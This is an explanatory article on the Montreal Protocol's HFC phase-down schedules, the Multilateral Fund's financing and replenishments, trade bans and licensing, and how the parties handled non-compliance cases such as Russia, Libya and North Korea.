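| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 40% in 2024 | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 70% in 2029 | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
| Fourth cut | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |
| Fifth cut | 85% in 2036 | none | none |

Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which are not Article 5 parties, start more slowly than other industrial countries. They add 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline instead of 15, cut by only 5 per cent from 2020 and by 35 per cent from 2025, and join the common schedule in 2029. Azerbaijan asked for the same treatment in 2026.

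Group 2 gains more than a two-year delay in the final cut, from 2045 to 2047. Its members can still consume 70 per cent of their baseline in 2046, when Group 1 is already down to 20 per cent. From 2028 to 2046, a Group 2 country can consume the equivalent of 16 years at its baseline, against 12.8 for a Group 1 country. The later baseline years may add to this advantage. According to the Secretariat's briefing, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. If a country's consumption kept growing at 10 per cent a year, its average for 2024 to 2026 would be 46 per cent higher than its average for 2020 to 2022.

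In January 2047 a Group 2 country's limit falls from 70 per cent of its baseline to 15 per cent in a single step, so it will have to start converting well before then. Countries with very hot climates can claim a separate exemption, under criteria set by the parties, for equipment that has to work at high temperatures.

The final cuts also differ, at 85 per cent for industrial countries and Group 2 and 80 per cent for Group 1, so most Article 5 parties will have a looser limit even after every delay has run out. Different baselines widen the gap. Suppose three countries, one under each schedule, each averaged 10 million tonnes of HFCs in its baseline years and had an HCFC baseline of 10 million tonnes, both in carbon dioxide equivalent. The industrial country's baseline is 11.5 million tonnes and its final limit about 1.7 million. The two Article 5 countries have baselines of 16.5 million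 tonnes, and their final limits are 3.3 million in Group 1 and about 2.5 million in Group 2.

The amendment sets no date for Group 1 to reach 85 per cent. The parties could add one by adjustment, but Group 1 countries make up most of the Article 5 parties and could block it if it came to a vote.

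## How did the Multilateral Fund tie money to the deadlines?

Even with extra time, a refrigerator maker in India or China had to retool its factory and buy a more expensive coolant when its deadline came. The 1987 treaty had promised help without saying how much or who would pay. In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover these costs. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' compliance would depend on this help. The Fund's managers later made most payments conditional on compliance.

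### The London bargain

China had called for an international ozone fund since 1989. India's delegation in London, led by the environment minister Maneka Gandhi, went further and asked the parties to make developing countries' obligations "subject to" the arrival of money and technology, so that the controls would not bind a country that received neither. Industrial countries resisted because each developing country could then have decided for itself whether it had received enough.

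The United States at first opposed any new money. In May 1990 it told other governments that the World Bank could cover the costs from its existing resources. The sums were small, but White House officials expected climate talks to begin soon and feared that developing countries would then demand a similar fund, many times larger, for giving up coal and oil. Allied governments and members of Congress objected, and about two weeks before the London meeting the administration changed its position.

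The Fund began in January 1991 as a three-year interim arrangement with a budget of $160 million, which would rise by up to $80 million if India and China joined. The American share was a quarter, or $40 million to $60 million over the three years. The United States could easily afford this, because Congress had recently begun to tax CFCs and expected to collect several billion dollars within five years. In 1992 the parties made the Fund permanent.

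American worries about precedent shaped the treaty text. Article 10, which sets up the Fund, ends with a paragraph making the arrangement "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. In the preamble, the parties also added two reasons for paying: the amount needed was predictable, and it could make a substantial difference to a scientifically established problem. Both were true of CFCs. Governments knew which chemicals they had to replace and roughly how much of each the developing countries used, so they could estimate the total cost, which nobody could do for carbon dioxide.

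### If the help is inadequate

India did not get the "subject to" wording, and the parties settled on a weaker formula, now paragraph 5 of Article 5 in the text published by UNEP. Under it, developing countries' capacity to meet the controls and their implementation of them "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation and technology transfer. The parties thus acknowledged that poor countries cannot comply without help, but did not release them from their obligations if the help does not come.

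Under paragraphs 6 and 7, a country that has taken "all practicable steps" to comply may notify the Secretariat in writing that it cannot meet its obligations because the finance or technology has been inadequate. The Secretariat passes the notice to all parties, which must consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action". Until that meeting, nobody may invoke the non-compliance procedure against the country.

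This protection lasts only until the next annual meeting of the parties, so a country is safe for about twelve months if it gives notice just after a meeting, but for only a few weeks if it gives notice just before one. Extending the protection requires a decision of the parties, by consensus or, failing that, by the same double majority as an adjustment. A majority of the contributors can therefore block an extension, and a majority of the developing countries can block a response they dislike.

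No Article 5 party is known to have used the procedure. A country that fell behind could usually obtain a new timetable, and often more money, through the Implementation Committee without accusing anyone of breaking a promise. Most countries also signed funding agreements in which they accepted a fixed sum and gave up the right to claim more for the same chemicals, so they could not easily call the sum inadequate later. Perhaps the closest case is North Korea, which exceeded its HCFC limits after United Nations sanctions held up its Fund projects, but the parties treated this as ordinary non-compliance.

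The clause may still have strengthened developing countries' bargaining position, since contributors knew a large user could invoke it. Industrial countries that wanted earlier deadlines for developing countries also had a reason to pay on time, because the review due by 1995 had to consider whether the help was arriving.

### Who controls the money

Under Article 10, the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, on top of any other aid. Incremental costs are those a country would not have had without the Protocol. The Fund covers only agreed costs, so a country and the Fund's Executive Committee must first settle which costs count. Non-Article 5 parties contribute according to the scale used for United Nations dues, adjusted for the smaller number of contributors. They may provide up to a fifth of their share as bilateral projects.

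According to UNEP's briefing for the Kigali meeting, each group of parties elects its own seven members of the Executive Committee, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. Lesotho held the chair in 2026, with Australia as vice-chair.

The committee tries to reach consensus. If it had to vote, a decision would need two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the contributors and a majority of the recipients. With all fourteen members voting, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group of seven. All seven contributors and three recipients would make ten votes, but the decision would still fail.

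At the World Bank, by contrast, a country's votes depend largely on its shareholding, and rich countries hold most of the shares. This is why the United States wanted the Bank to run the Fund and developing countries did not. The Bank became one of four agencies that carry out the Fund's projects, along with the UN's development, environment and industrial organisations. The committee decides what they may spend.

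Contributors calculate their payments in dollars but often pay in their own currencies, so the money can lose value before it arrives. Since 1999 the parties have let contributors fix an exchange rate for each three-year period. This makes payment simpler and, the parties hope, more punctual, but the Fund receives less in dollar terms if a contributor's currency falls.

### What the Fund will pay for

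In the early 1990s the parties adopted a list of costs that can count as incremental, including those of converting a factory, buying patents and designs, training staff, retiring equipment early, importing substitutes and, for a limited time, paying more for ingredients. The Fund subtracts any savings from the change, such as lower electricity use, and expects countries to choose the cheapest workable option.

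The Fund also caps what it will pay for each kilogram of chemical eliminated. The caps differ between industries because it costs more to redesign a shop refrigerator than to change the gas that blows insulating foam. For example, a firm might use 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year to make commercial refrigerators. If new equipment and training cost $330,000, a more expensive coolant adds $40,000 in the first year, and better machinery saves $20,000, the firm's incremental cost is $350,000. At the cap of $15.21 per kilogram, the Fund would pay no more than $304,200, and the firm would have to cover the other $45,800. If foreign investors owned 40 per cent of the firm, the grant would fall by 40 per cent, to $182,520.

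The caps can be generous. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel compared them with past costs in slides for its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The figures below are for ending HCFC use, in dollars per kilogram.

| Industry | Cap in the guidelines | Past cost, China | Past cost, 14 other larger users |
|---|---|---|---|
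| Industrial and commercial refrigeration | 15.21 | 6.97 | 14.57 |
| Room air conditioners | 7.15 | 4.74 | 10.05 |
| Polyurethane foam | 7.83 | – | 7.37 |
| Servicing existing equipment | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

China converted its refrigeration factories for less than half the cap, probably because they were large. The other countries' air-conditioner factories cost more than the cap to convert, so the cap is not an absolute limit. The total bill for these fifteen countries is $338 million or $461 million, depending on which of the two sets of prices is used.

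The Fund does not pay for factory capacity that firms installed after a cut-off date, which is July 1995 for CFCs and September 2007 for HCFCs. For HFCs, the date is January 2020 for the first group of developing countries and January 2024 for the second. Without a cut-off date, investors could have built a plant with the old technology and then asked the Fund to pay for replacing it.

The cut-off solves only part of the problem with late baselines. A factory built in 2008 was too new to qualify for a grant, but it still raised its country's HCFC baseline and therefore the country's legal limit for every year until 2030. The cut-off gave the owner less reason to build the factory, but the government could still gain from the higher limit.

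The Fund gives smaller grants to plants with foreign owners because its purpose is to help developing countries, not multinational companies with plants in them. Plants that export much of their output to industrial countries also receive less. The panel had no full record of factory ownership for its 2026 estimate, so it took 15 per cent off all manufacturing grants. Bahrain questioned this deduction in July 2026. The panel defended it as a reasonable assumption carried over from earlier estimates, and the parties asked the panel to check the figure against the Secretariat's records.

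Paying by the kilogram works badly for countries that use very little. A small island state needs laws, import licences, and trained customs officers and technicians even if it imports only a few tonnes of coolant a year. The Fund therefore gives the smallest users lump sums, starting at $135,000 for the first stage of a country's HFC plan. The panel found that fixed costs take between 30 and 60 per cent of small users' funding, and that training technicians takes up to 47 per cent in the very smallest, leaving little for replacing equipment.

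The Fund also pays for the government offices that manage the phase-outs, which the panel estimated would cost $45 million for 2027–2029. These offices collect the consumption figures and issue the import permits that the country and the Fund need to know whether the country is meeting its limits.

### Payment against results

In its first years the Fund mostly paid for projects one factory at a time. Each project removed a known amount of CFCs, but it did not stop another firm in the same country from using more. From the late 1990s the committee moved to agreements covering a whole industry, and later a whole country. Under these agreements, the government accepts a maximum level of consumption or production for every year, and the committee agrees in principle to a total grant, which it pays in instalments.

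To get the next instalment, the country must show that it kept within its limits and did the work it had promised. For larger users, an independent verifier checks the figures, usually against import licences, customs records and factory accounts. The government can move money between activities as long as it meets the limits, so it gains or loses depending on how well it chooses.

If a country exceeds its limit, the committee may withhold the instalment and reduce the total grant by a set amount for each excess kilogram. In many agreements with small users of HCFCs, the reduction is $180 per kilogram weighted by ozone-depleting potential. HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055, so the reduction is $9.90 per actual kilogram. That is about twice the $4.80 the Fund pays to eliminate a kilogram in servicing, so a country that took the money and kept using the chemical would be worse off.

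The last instalment matters most, because the Fund has no leverage over a country once it has paid everything. Under its rules for HCFC plans, the committee withholds 10 per cent of the money until the end. By early 2026, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, 116 developing countries had agreements to end HCFC consumption completely by 2030. Another 25 had agreements covering only part of their consumption, and the committee had cancelled the plans of three.

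### Closing China's CFC factories

China was the largest remaining CFC producer in the developing world when the committee approved its plan in March 1999. The Fund promised $150 million over about ten years, most of it in yearly instalments of $13 million, with the World Bank supervising. In return, China agreed to keep production below a set limit each year and end it by 2010.

The Protocol alone would have let China make about 47,000 tonnes a year until the end of 2004 and then required it to halve that amount. The agreement set a limit of about 45,000 tonnes for 1999, 30,000 for 2003 and just under 19,000 for 2005. By 2003 China had to produce about a third less than the Protocol allowed. Yearly limits mattered because a government with no binding cut until 2005 could have put off every closure until 2004 and then asked for more time.

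The government divided each year's limit among the factories through quotas and used the grant to compensate those that closed. Verifiers visited the plants and compared reported output with purchases of raw materials, chiefly carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. A factory that understated its CFC production would have had trouble accounting for the carbon tetrachloride it had bought.

The Fund paid China $150 million, a little over $3 for each kilogram of its yearly CFC output. The price was low partly because the money compensated owners for closing their plants and did not buy them new ones to make substitutes. China closed its last plants in July 2007, two and a half years early, apart from a small amount of production for asthma inhalers. Under a similar agreement, India received $82 million to close its CFC factories.

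The agreement was only partly payment for results. China received the first instalment before it had cut anything, and it would have had to end production by 2010 even without a grant. The Fund paid for a steady decline with outside inspection along the way. After the last payment, the Fund had no instalment left to withhold under this agreement, and the ban depended on China's own enforcement.

The committee later followed the same method for China's HCFC factories, and in 2013 it agreed in principle to pay up to $385 million to close them. The panel's estimate includes $47.08 million for the third stage of that plan, half in 2027–2029 and half in 2030–2032.

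### Access to the substitutes

Money could not guarantee that a developing country would get the technology. Article 10A, which the parties also added in London, requires every party to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". But chemical companies owned the patents on the main substitutes, and the article, which binds governments, gives them no power to make a company sell.

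India ran into this problem with HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Indian chemical firms wanted to make it themselves and asked foreign producers for the process. They reported that one company wanted $25 million, several times what they thought the technology was worth. The other offers they described were a joint venture controlled by the foreign company or a licence that restricted exports. To the Indian side, such terms looked like a refusal. The foreign producers had spent heavily to develop the technology and had little reason to help a low-cost competitor enter the market.

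The Fund's rules let it pay for patents and royalties, but because it was concerned with cost, it was unlikely to pay whatever a patent owner asked. India's fear in 1990 of depending on foreign firms was therefore reasonable, and Article 10A did little to address it. In the 2000s, an Indian company began making HFC-134a with a process it had developed itself.

The dispute had less effect on the phase-out, because a refrigerator maker could import HFC-134a or avoid it. Haier in China and Godrej in India switched some models to hydrocarbons, cheap gases that no company controlled, with technical help from Germany. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so the factories needed ventilation and gas detectors, which the Fund could pay for. Firms that chose HFC-134a had to plan a second conversion after the Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under control in 2016.

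### The replenishments

The parties agree on a new budget every three years. Part of it is usually money left over from the previous period, plus interest in some years, so the total overstates new contributions. The table separates new contributions from the rest, in millions of dollars.

| Period | New contributions | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 510 |
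| 1997–1999 | 466 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | – | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 695 |

The parties agreed on the latest budget in Kigali on 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reported a total of $695 million, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over. The headline budget was 28 per cent lower than in the previous period.

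The fall in new money is larger. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the record $965 million for 2024–2026 as a single sum. If it was all new, contributions fell by 63 per cent, to $360 million. If a quarter was carried over, they still fell by half. The $360 million is less than contributors promised in any earlier period except the first. Prices in the United States have more than doubled since 1991, so in real terms it is probably the smallest amount they have ever promised.

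The expert panel had asked for much more. In July 2026 it estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. By the Kigali meeting it had lowered the range to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The agreed budget covers 57 per cent of the bottom of that range and 41 per cent of the top. The Environmental Investigation Agency recommended a sum close to the previous budget of $965 million.

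Contributors had argued that the panel's method exaggerated the need. At the July talks in Bangkok, Australia and the United States said that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large sums being carried over. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to start from countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum they are allowed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties*, 2026).

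That last objection has some force. The panel, as instructed, calculated the cost of cuts from each country's baseline rather than its actual use. Suppose a country has an HFC baseline of 100 tonnes and uses 80. The 10 per cent cut due in 2029 lowers its limit to 90 tonnes, which it already meets, but the panel would still count 10 tonnes to eliminate. Gaps between baseline and use are likely because a country's HFC baseline includes 65 per cent of its old HCFC baseline, however much HFC it now uses. The panel also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029, and conceded to Japan that this was optimistic.

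Developing countries replied that their needs were growing. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the panel's findings. Others asked for money for work that the panel had described but left out of its total, such as collecting and reusing old coolant. Cuba stressed the fixed costs of small countries. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that a group of civil society organisations in Kigali called for "adequate and predictable" funding to meet the needs of African countries in particular. Demand for cooling is rising fast in many of these countries, and a country that is below its limit today may exceed it in 2029.

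The $335 million left over is weaker evidence than the contributors suggested. The Fund pays in instalments, and only after a country has an approved plan, so money can go unspent because governments are slow or because they do not need it. In spring 2026, 42 of the developing countries that had ratified the Kigali Amendment still had no approved HFC plan. The carry-over does show that the Fund could not spend all of its last budget in three years, and a larger budget now might have met the same delays.

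Much of the panel's estimate also depended on when the Fund paid. The panel estimated that the main HFC plans would cost about $2.2 billion over the nine years to 2035. In its lower scenario, the share for 2027–2029 was $853 million if the Fund paid early and $586 million if it paid more gradually. The parties can therefore postpone some spending without missing a deadline, but this would add to the costs for 2030–2032, which the panel already puts at $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

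Spending on HCFCs is harder to delay because the 2030 phase-out is so close. The panel's July estimate for HCFCs in 2027–2029 was at least $451 million, and offices, agencies and other standing costs came to $129 million. If those figures are right, a budget of $695 million leaves about $115 million for HFCs, compared with the panel's lowest HFC estimate of $702 million.

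## What happened to countries that stayed out or missed a deadline?

The Multilateral Fund could reward and penalise developing countries that had joined the Protocol, but not governments that stayed out or industrial members, which were not entitled to grants. The parties therefore needed other kinds of pressure. They banned trade with non-members, and they gave members that missed a deadline a new timetable, with the loss of trading rights as a last resort.

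### Trade bans against outsiders

Article 4 of the 1987 text required members to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, to keep firms from making CFCs in non-member countries and shipping them back to members. The bans took effect in stages, and later amendments extended them to new chemicals.

| From | What members had to stop |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Importing CFCs and halons from outsiders |
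| January 1993 | Exporting CFCs and halons to outsiders |
| May 1993 | Importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers |
| August 1993 | Trading in the CFCs and solvents added in London |
| November 2000 | Trading in methyl bromide |
| January 2004 | Trading in HCFCs |
| January 2033 | Trading in HFCs |

A country counts as an "outsider" for chemicals added by an amendment if it has not accepted that amendment, even if it belongs to the Protocol.

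The 1987 text treated exports less strictly. It banned only Article 5 parties from exporting to non-members. After 1992, an industrial country could still sell to non-members, but it could no longer subtract those sales when calculating its consumption. A country that made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and sold 300 of them to a non-member would have had to count all 1,000 as its own consumption. In London in 1990, the parties replaced this rule with a ban on all members' exports to non-members.

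The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, for example, but the finished board held no trace of it, so a customs officer could not tell how it had been made. In 1993 the parties concluded that such a ban was not feasible.

A country outside the Protocol could escape the trade bans if it supplied the same data as members and the parties found that it fully met the control measures. The parties exempted Colombia on this basis in 1992, a year before it joined. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, ended its CFC consumption in 1996, on the industrial countries' timetable.

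This exception was much less useful to poor countries because it required compliance with the industrial countries' limits in Article 2 and did not mention the delays in Article 5. A developing country that stayed out would therefore have had to meet the earlier deadlines to keep trading, while one that joined had ten more years.

### Would the bans have survived a trade dispute?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade in 1987, forbade most import bans and required its members to treat each other's goods alike. It made an exception for measures needed to protect human, animal or plant life. It also allowed measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if a country restricted its own production or consumption too. A government relying on either exception could not discriminate arbitrarily between countries "where the same conditions prevail". A GATT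 official advised the Protocol's negotiators that trade bans of the kind they were drafting could fit within these exceptions.

The drafters had a good case because members were cutting their own use of the same chemicals, and the exception for compliant outsiders made the bans depend on what a country did, not only on whether it had signed. Their case was again weakest on developing countries. Members could trade with a developing country that had joined but not with one that had stayed out, even if both used the same amount of CFCs per person. The best answer was that the country that hadn't joined could do so at any time and receive the same delay and, after 1990, the same money. No government ever brought a case, so no trade panel has ruled on the question.

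By 2009 every state in the United Nations had joined the Protocol, so the original trade bans applied to almost nobody. The HFC trade ban may still apply to some countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 173 parties to the Kigali Amendment in July 2026, 25 short of the full membership. Some governments may be unable to ratify for reasons that a trade ban cannot change. Yemen told the November 2025 meeting that it was willing to ratify but could not do so at present, and referred to a coup. If Yemen still has not ratified in 2033, parties to the amendment will have to stop selling it HFCs.

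### Import and export licences

A trade ban depends on customs officers knowing what is in a cylinder and who may ship it, and in the mid-1990s many did not. Industrial countries had stopped making CFCs for their own use, but factories in Russia and the developing world still produced them cheaply. Smugglers sold new CFCs as recycled ones, which importers could still buy legally.

In 1997 the parties responded with the Montreal Amendment, which added Article 4B. The article requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances, including used, recycled and reclaimed material. This requirement began in January 2000, or three months after the amendment took effect for a country if that was later. Article 5 parties again had longer, until 2002 for methyl bromide and 2005 for HCFCs. Licensing for HFCs was generally due in 2019, but Article 5 parties could wait until 2021.

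In a typical licensing system, an importer applies for permission to bring in a stated quantity, customs officers check the shipment against the licence, and the ministry adds up the year's licences to see how close the country is to its limit. Many governments also divide the national limit into quotas for each importer, although Article 4B does not require this. Licences also let two governments compare their records and look into discrepancies, such as when one has recorded an export of 50 tonnes and the other an import of 20.

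Nepal's customs officers seized 74 tonnes of CFCs that traders had brought in without licences, almost three times the country's yearly baseline of 27 tonnes. Releasing them all at once would have put Nepal far over its limit. The parties agreed that Nepal could sell no more than 27 tonnes of the seized stock in 2004, 13.5 tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006, and then about 4 tonnes a year until 2010.

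Most countries now have a licensing system, but the systems vary in quality. In 2025 the parties still had to press Djibouti and San Marino for evidence that they had one. In July 2026 Canada, Australia, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed tightening the systems to cover goods in transit and in free trade zones. They also wanted the Secretariat to announce, by 30 September each year, which parties had not reported their data. India objected that naming countries could be seen as punitive. The African Group proposed standard procedures for seizures, a study of open-source licensing software and an assessment of training needs. Many developing countries wanted any new measures to be voluntary, and the parties failed to agree in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat says they will take the matter up again next year.

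### How the parties handle a missed deadline

The 1987 treaty left the parties to decide how to deal with members that broke its rules. They adopted an interim procedure in London in 1990 and a permanent one in Copenhagen in 1992.

Each party must report its production, imports and exports for the previous year by 30 September, and failure to report is itself a breach. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their 2024 figures. The four that had not were Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*).

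The Secretariat compares each country's figures with its limits and asks about any excess. Some excesses have an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or a shipment that a factory used up to make another chemical. If the country does not reply within three months, or its reply does not resolve the matter, the Secretariat refers the case to the Implementation Committee. A country can also refer itself by admitting that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Any party may report another, but governments rarely do.

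The committee has ten members, two from each of the United Nations' five regional groups, who serve for two years. A country whose case is under review may send officials to explain what went wrong, but it cannot help write the recommendation, even if it sits on the committee.

Usually the committee asks for a plan of action that sets a consumption limit for each year and lists the laws or quotas the government will use to meet it. The Meeting of the Parties then adopts the plan as a decision, which in effect gives that country a further delay. The country is still in breach of the treaty, but while it keeps to the plan, the other parties treat it as a member in good standing, so it can keep trading and, if eligible, receiving grants.

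The parties also have a list of possible responses, adopted in 1992. They can offer help with data, technology or money, issue a caution, or suspend specific rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to financial assistance. In the usual caution, the parties warn that if the country fails again, they may apply Article 4, the trade ban designed for countries outside the treaty, and have exporters cut off its supply.

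The procedure depends on the figures that governments report. It did not catch the CFC-11 that factories in eastern China made illegally in the 2010s, because those figures did not include it.

### Russia and its neighbours

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC consumption. Their economies had collapsed after the end of communism, and as non-Article 5 parties they had neither a grace period nor access to the Fund.

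The Implementation Committee treated the warning as self-reporting, although the five governments had asked for more time and had not meant to confess to a future breach. The parties took up the cases in Vienna that December. They supported international help for the countries but wanted plans with yearly limits, and they restricted where Russia could export its chemicals. Otherwise Russian CFCs could have supplied the markets that Western producers had just left. Russia rejected the restriction, but the meeting recorded Russia's objection and adopted the decision anyway.

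The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund for environmental projects, gave Russia about $60 million to convert its factories. A group of governments gave additional money through the World Bank to close the plants that made the chemicals. The donors tied this help to cooperation with the committee, so a country that refused to submit a plan would have lost the funding as well.

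Russia consumed about 12,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1996, when its legal limit was zero, and about 24,000 in 2000, perhaps because firms were stocking up before the factories closed. The last plants shut in December 2000, and Russia reported no consumption the next year. It had missed its deadline by five years, less than half the extra time developing countries were given.

### Developing countries that missed their cuts

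In the first full year of data after the CFC freeze of July 1999, more than a dozen Article 5 parties appeared to have exceeded their baselines, and in 2001 the Protocol's parties asked them to explain. Some had unreliable figures. Others had in fact exceeded their baselines, including Libya, which used 985 weighted tonnes in 2001 against a baseline of about 717.

Libya's plan, agreed in 2003, required it to cut consumption to 710 tonnes that year, 610 in 2004 and 303 in 2005. The last two figures were below the treaty's general limits, so the plan forgave the years already missed but gave no extra time. Similarly, Paraguay consumed about 250 tonnes in 2005, when the 50 per cent cut should have held it to 105, and the plan that the parties approved in 2007 put it back on the general schedule. The next cut was already due by the time the data had arrived and the committee had met.

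Libya later missed the HCFC freeze as well, consuming 144 weighted tonnes in 2013 when its limit was about 118. This time its plan gave it more time to comply.

| Year | Limit in the treaty (t) | Limit in Libya's plan (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 107 | 122 |
| 2016–2017 | 107 | 118 |
| 2018–2019 | 107 | 107 |
| 2020–2021 | 77 | 77 |

Libya had until 2016 to reach the 2013 freeze level and until 2018 to make the cut due in 2015, but it had to make the 2020 cut on time. The parties closed the case only in November 2025, when they decided that Libya had returned to compliance and that no further action was needed. Libya had been through a civil war in the meantime, and a stricter response would probably not have worked faster.

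The 2024 HFC freeze has produced new cases of non-compliance. Sollberger and colleagues list Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia among the countries over their limits, along with Tajikistan, a non-Article 5 party. Saint Vincent proposed a plan that would return it to compliance only in 2035. The parties noted the prolonged timeline and asked for a revised plan once the Fund had approved the country's HFC programme.

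Mali could either submit a plan or ask to change its baseline. A country that can show it under-reported its past use can get a higher baseline, which raises all its later limits and can remove an apparent breach without any cut in consumption. At the same meeting, the parties approved new baseline data for eleven countries, six of them small Pacific islands. These corrections may well be justified, since most Article 5 parties' HFC baselines come from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted trade. But they also give governments a reason to look harder for missing imports in baseline years than in other years.

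### The first suspension

The parties suspended North Korea's rights in November 2025, 36 years after the Protocol took effect. The Ozone Secretariat's *MOP37* confirms that this suspension, made in Nairobi, was the first in the Protocol's history.

North Korea consumed about 91 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2013, against a baseline of 78, and also produced more than it was allowed. The parties agreed a plan with it in 2014, but it repeatedly exceeded the plan's limits for both production and consumption. The Nairobi decision suspends its right to trade HCFCs with any other party, so a government that licenses such a shipment would also be breaking the rules. The ban lasts until North Korea returns to compliance or the parties decide otherwise.

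The suspension may not achieve much. North Korea makes HCFCs itself, and a trade ban cannot close its factories. United Nations sanctions had already cut much of its trade. Those sanctions had also held up its Fund projects, so the parties punished North Korea for a failure that other international measures had made more likely. But it had had more than ten years to reduce its use, and the treaty's warnings would have meant little if the parties had kept repeating them without acting. The suspension also covers only one class of chemicals and leaves North Korea a member of the treaty.

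### The disputed committee seat

The same meeting in Nairobi ran past midnight over who should sit on the Implementation Committee. Five of the ten seats were due for renewal, including one reserved for the Eastern European regional group, which had not agreed on a candidate. The group was also arguing about its own membership, and Kyrgyzstan complained that some countries wanted to exclude the five Central Asian states, which had taken part for more than thirty years.

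According to Sollberger and colleagues, Kazakhstan had just nominated itself for the Fund's executive committee, and nobody objected. Czechia then nominated itself for the Implementation Committee. Russia opposed this, arguing that the parties should elect only candidates chosen by their regional groups. After a 90-minute break, 24 delegations supported Czechia, including Germany, France, Britain and the United States. Kyrgyzstan backed Russia. China suggested confirming the undisputed members and postponing only the contested seat, but Czechia and the European Union wanted a single decision. The parties left all five seats, including the four undisputed ones, to an extraordinary meeting in July 2026.

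The meeting took place in Bangkok on 14 July. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the Secretariat had received two nominations from the region and was ready for a vote. Megumi Seki, the head of the Secretariat, told delegates that this would be the first time in the Protocol's history that the parties could not find consensus. That is not quite accurate, since Russia objected in 1995, but the parties had never decided a question by vote.

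They did not do so in Bangkok either. The regional group's talks delayed the opening by nearly an hour, and the group then proposed Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan had offered another candidate but gave way. The parties approved Azerbaijan by acclamation, together with Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon and Norway, for terms running to the end of 2027. Azerbaijan had itself come before the committee after missing the 1996 CFC deadline.

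The dispute over the regional group continued through the week. Czechia and five other members of the European Union would accept Central Asian candidates for the Protocol's governing bodies only if all 23 members of the group agreed to each one. The Central Asian states refused to let the others decide whether they belonged to the group. The working group deferred the question to the November meeting in Kigali.

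## Did developing countries actually converge?

Since 2015 the Protocol has set the same limit of zero for developed and developing countries on CFCs, halons, methyl bromide and the two main solvents, apart from exempted uses. HCFCs are due to follow in 2030. Nearly all developing countries have kept to this schedule, according to government-reported figures. Air measurements have twice revealed large emissions missing from those figures.

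### CFCs and halons

Article 5 parties' CFC baselines added up to roughly 160,000 tonnes a year, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The schedule halved the permitted amount in 2005, cut it to about 24,000 tonnes in 2007 and reduced it to zero in 2010. China had more than a third of the baseline total, so the closure of its last CFC plants in 2007 accounted for much of the reduction.

Most Article 5 parties had no CFC factories and only had to cut imports. The Dominican Republic's baseline was about 540 weighted tonnes. IndexMundi's *Consumption of all Ozone-Depleting Substances in ODP metric tons*, which republishes United Nations data, gives the country's CFC consumption year by year.

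| Year | Limit (t) | Consumption (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 540 from July | 752 |
| 2000 | 540 | 402 |
| 2005 | 270 | 204 |
| 2007 | 81 | 24 |
| 2009 | 81 | 28 |

Consumption peaked in the year the freeze began and almost halved the next year. Importers could legally stock up before July 1999, and the drop in 2000 suggests that they did. After that the country stayed ahead of the schedule, and by 2007 it was using less than a third of what the treaty allowed.

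Others, such as Libya and Paraguay, went over their limits for a time. One of the last difficulties was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs as a propellant. The agenda for the parties' November 2008 meeting in Doha (UNEP, 2008) included possible breaches by developing countries that made the inhalers, including Bangladesh. From 2010 the parties granted the remaining manufacturers essential-use exemptions for CFCs, totalling roughly 2,000 tonnes in the first year, a little over 1 per cent of the group's combined baselines.

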